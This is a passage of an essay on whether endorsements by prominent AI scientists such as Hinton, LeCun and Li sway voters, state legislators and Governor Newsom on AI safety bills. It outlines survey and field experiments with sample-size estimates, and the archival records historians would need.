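The evidence suggests that when everyone already knows a famous scientist's views, an endorsement works more by giving lawmakers political cover and drawing attention than by providing information. The evidence is weaker on whether cover or attention changes votes. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann interviewed the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who finds that party alignments and the capacity of state institutions shape which AI policies states adopt. A scientist's letter does not change party alignments or institutional capacity.

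### What would settle it

Researchers could fairly easily test whether endorsements move voters by giving everyone the same summary of a safety bill, followed by Hinton's support, LeCun's opposition, both, an unnamed professor's support, or nothing. To reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each, or 8,000 in all. Comparing the group that saw only Hinton's support with the unnamed professor's group would show how much Hinton's fame adds. Comparing it with the group that heard from both men would show how much LeCun's opposition reduces the effect of Hinton's support.

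Legislators are harder to study because there are so few of them. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research about pending proposals, so such experiments are feasible. A campaign could send every office the same letter and choose at random which offices see the famous signatures first. But California has only 120 legislators, and with 60 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a shift in the vote of about 25 percentage points or more, far larger than any letter is likely to cause. They would need to pool many bills and states, and to record how members intended to vote before the letter arrived.

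No experiment can explain a single governor's veto. Historians would need dated records from Newsom's office, such as staff memos, meeting notes and early drafts of the veto message. If his staff drafted the veto before looking for a scientist, Li provided political cover. Notes of Newsom asking his advisers whether Hinton or LeCun was right about the danger would instead suggest that he looked to scientists for information.
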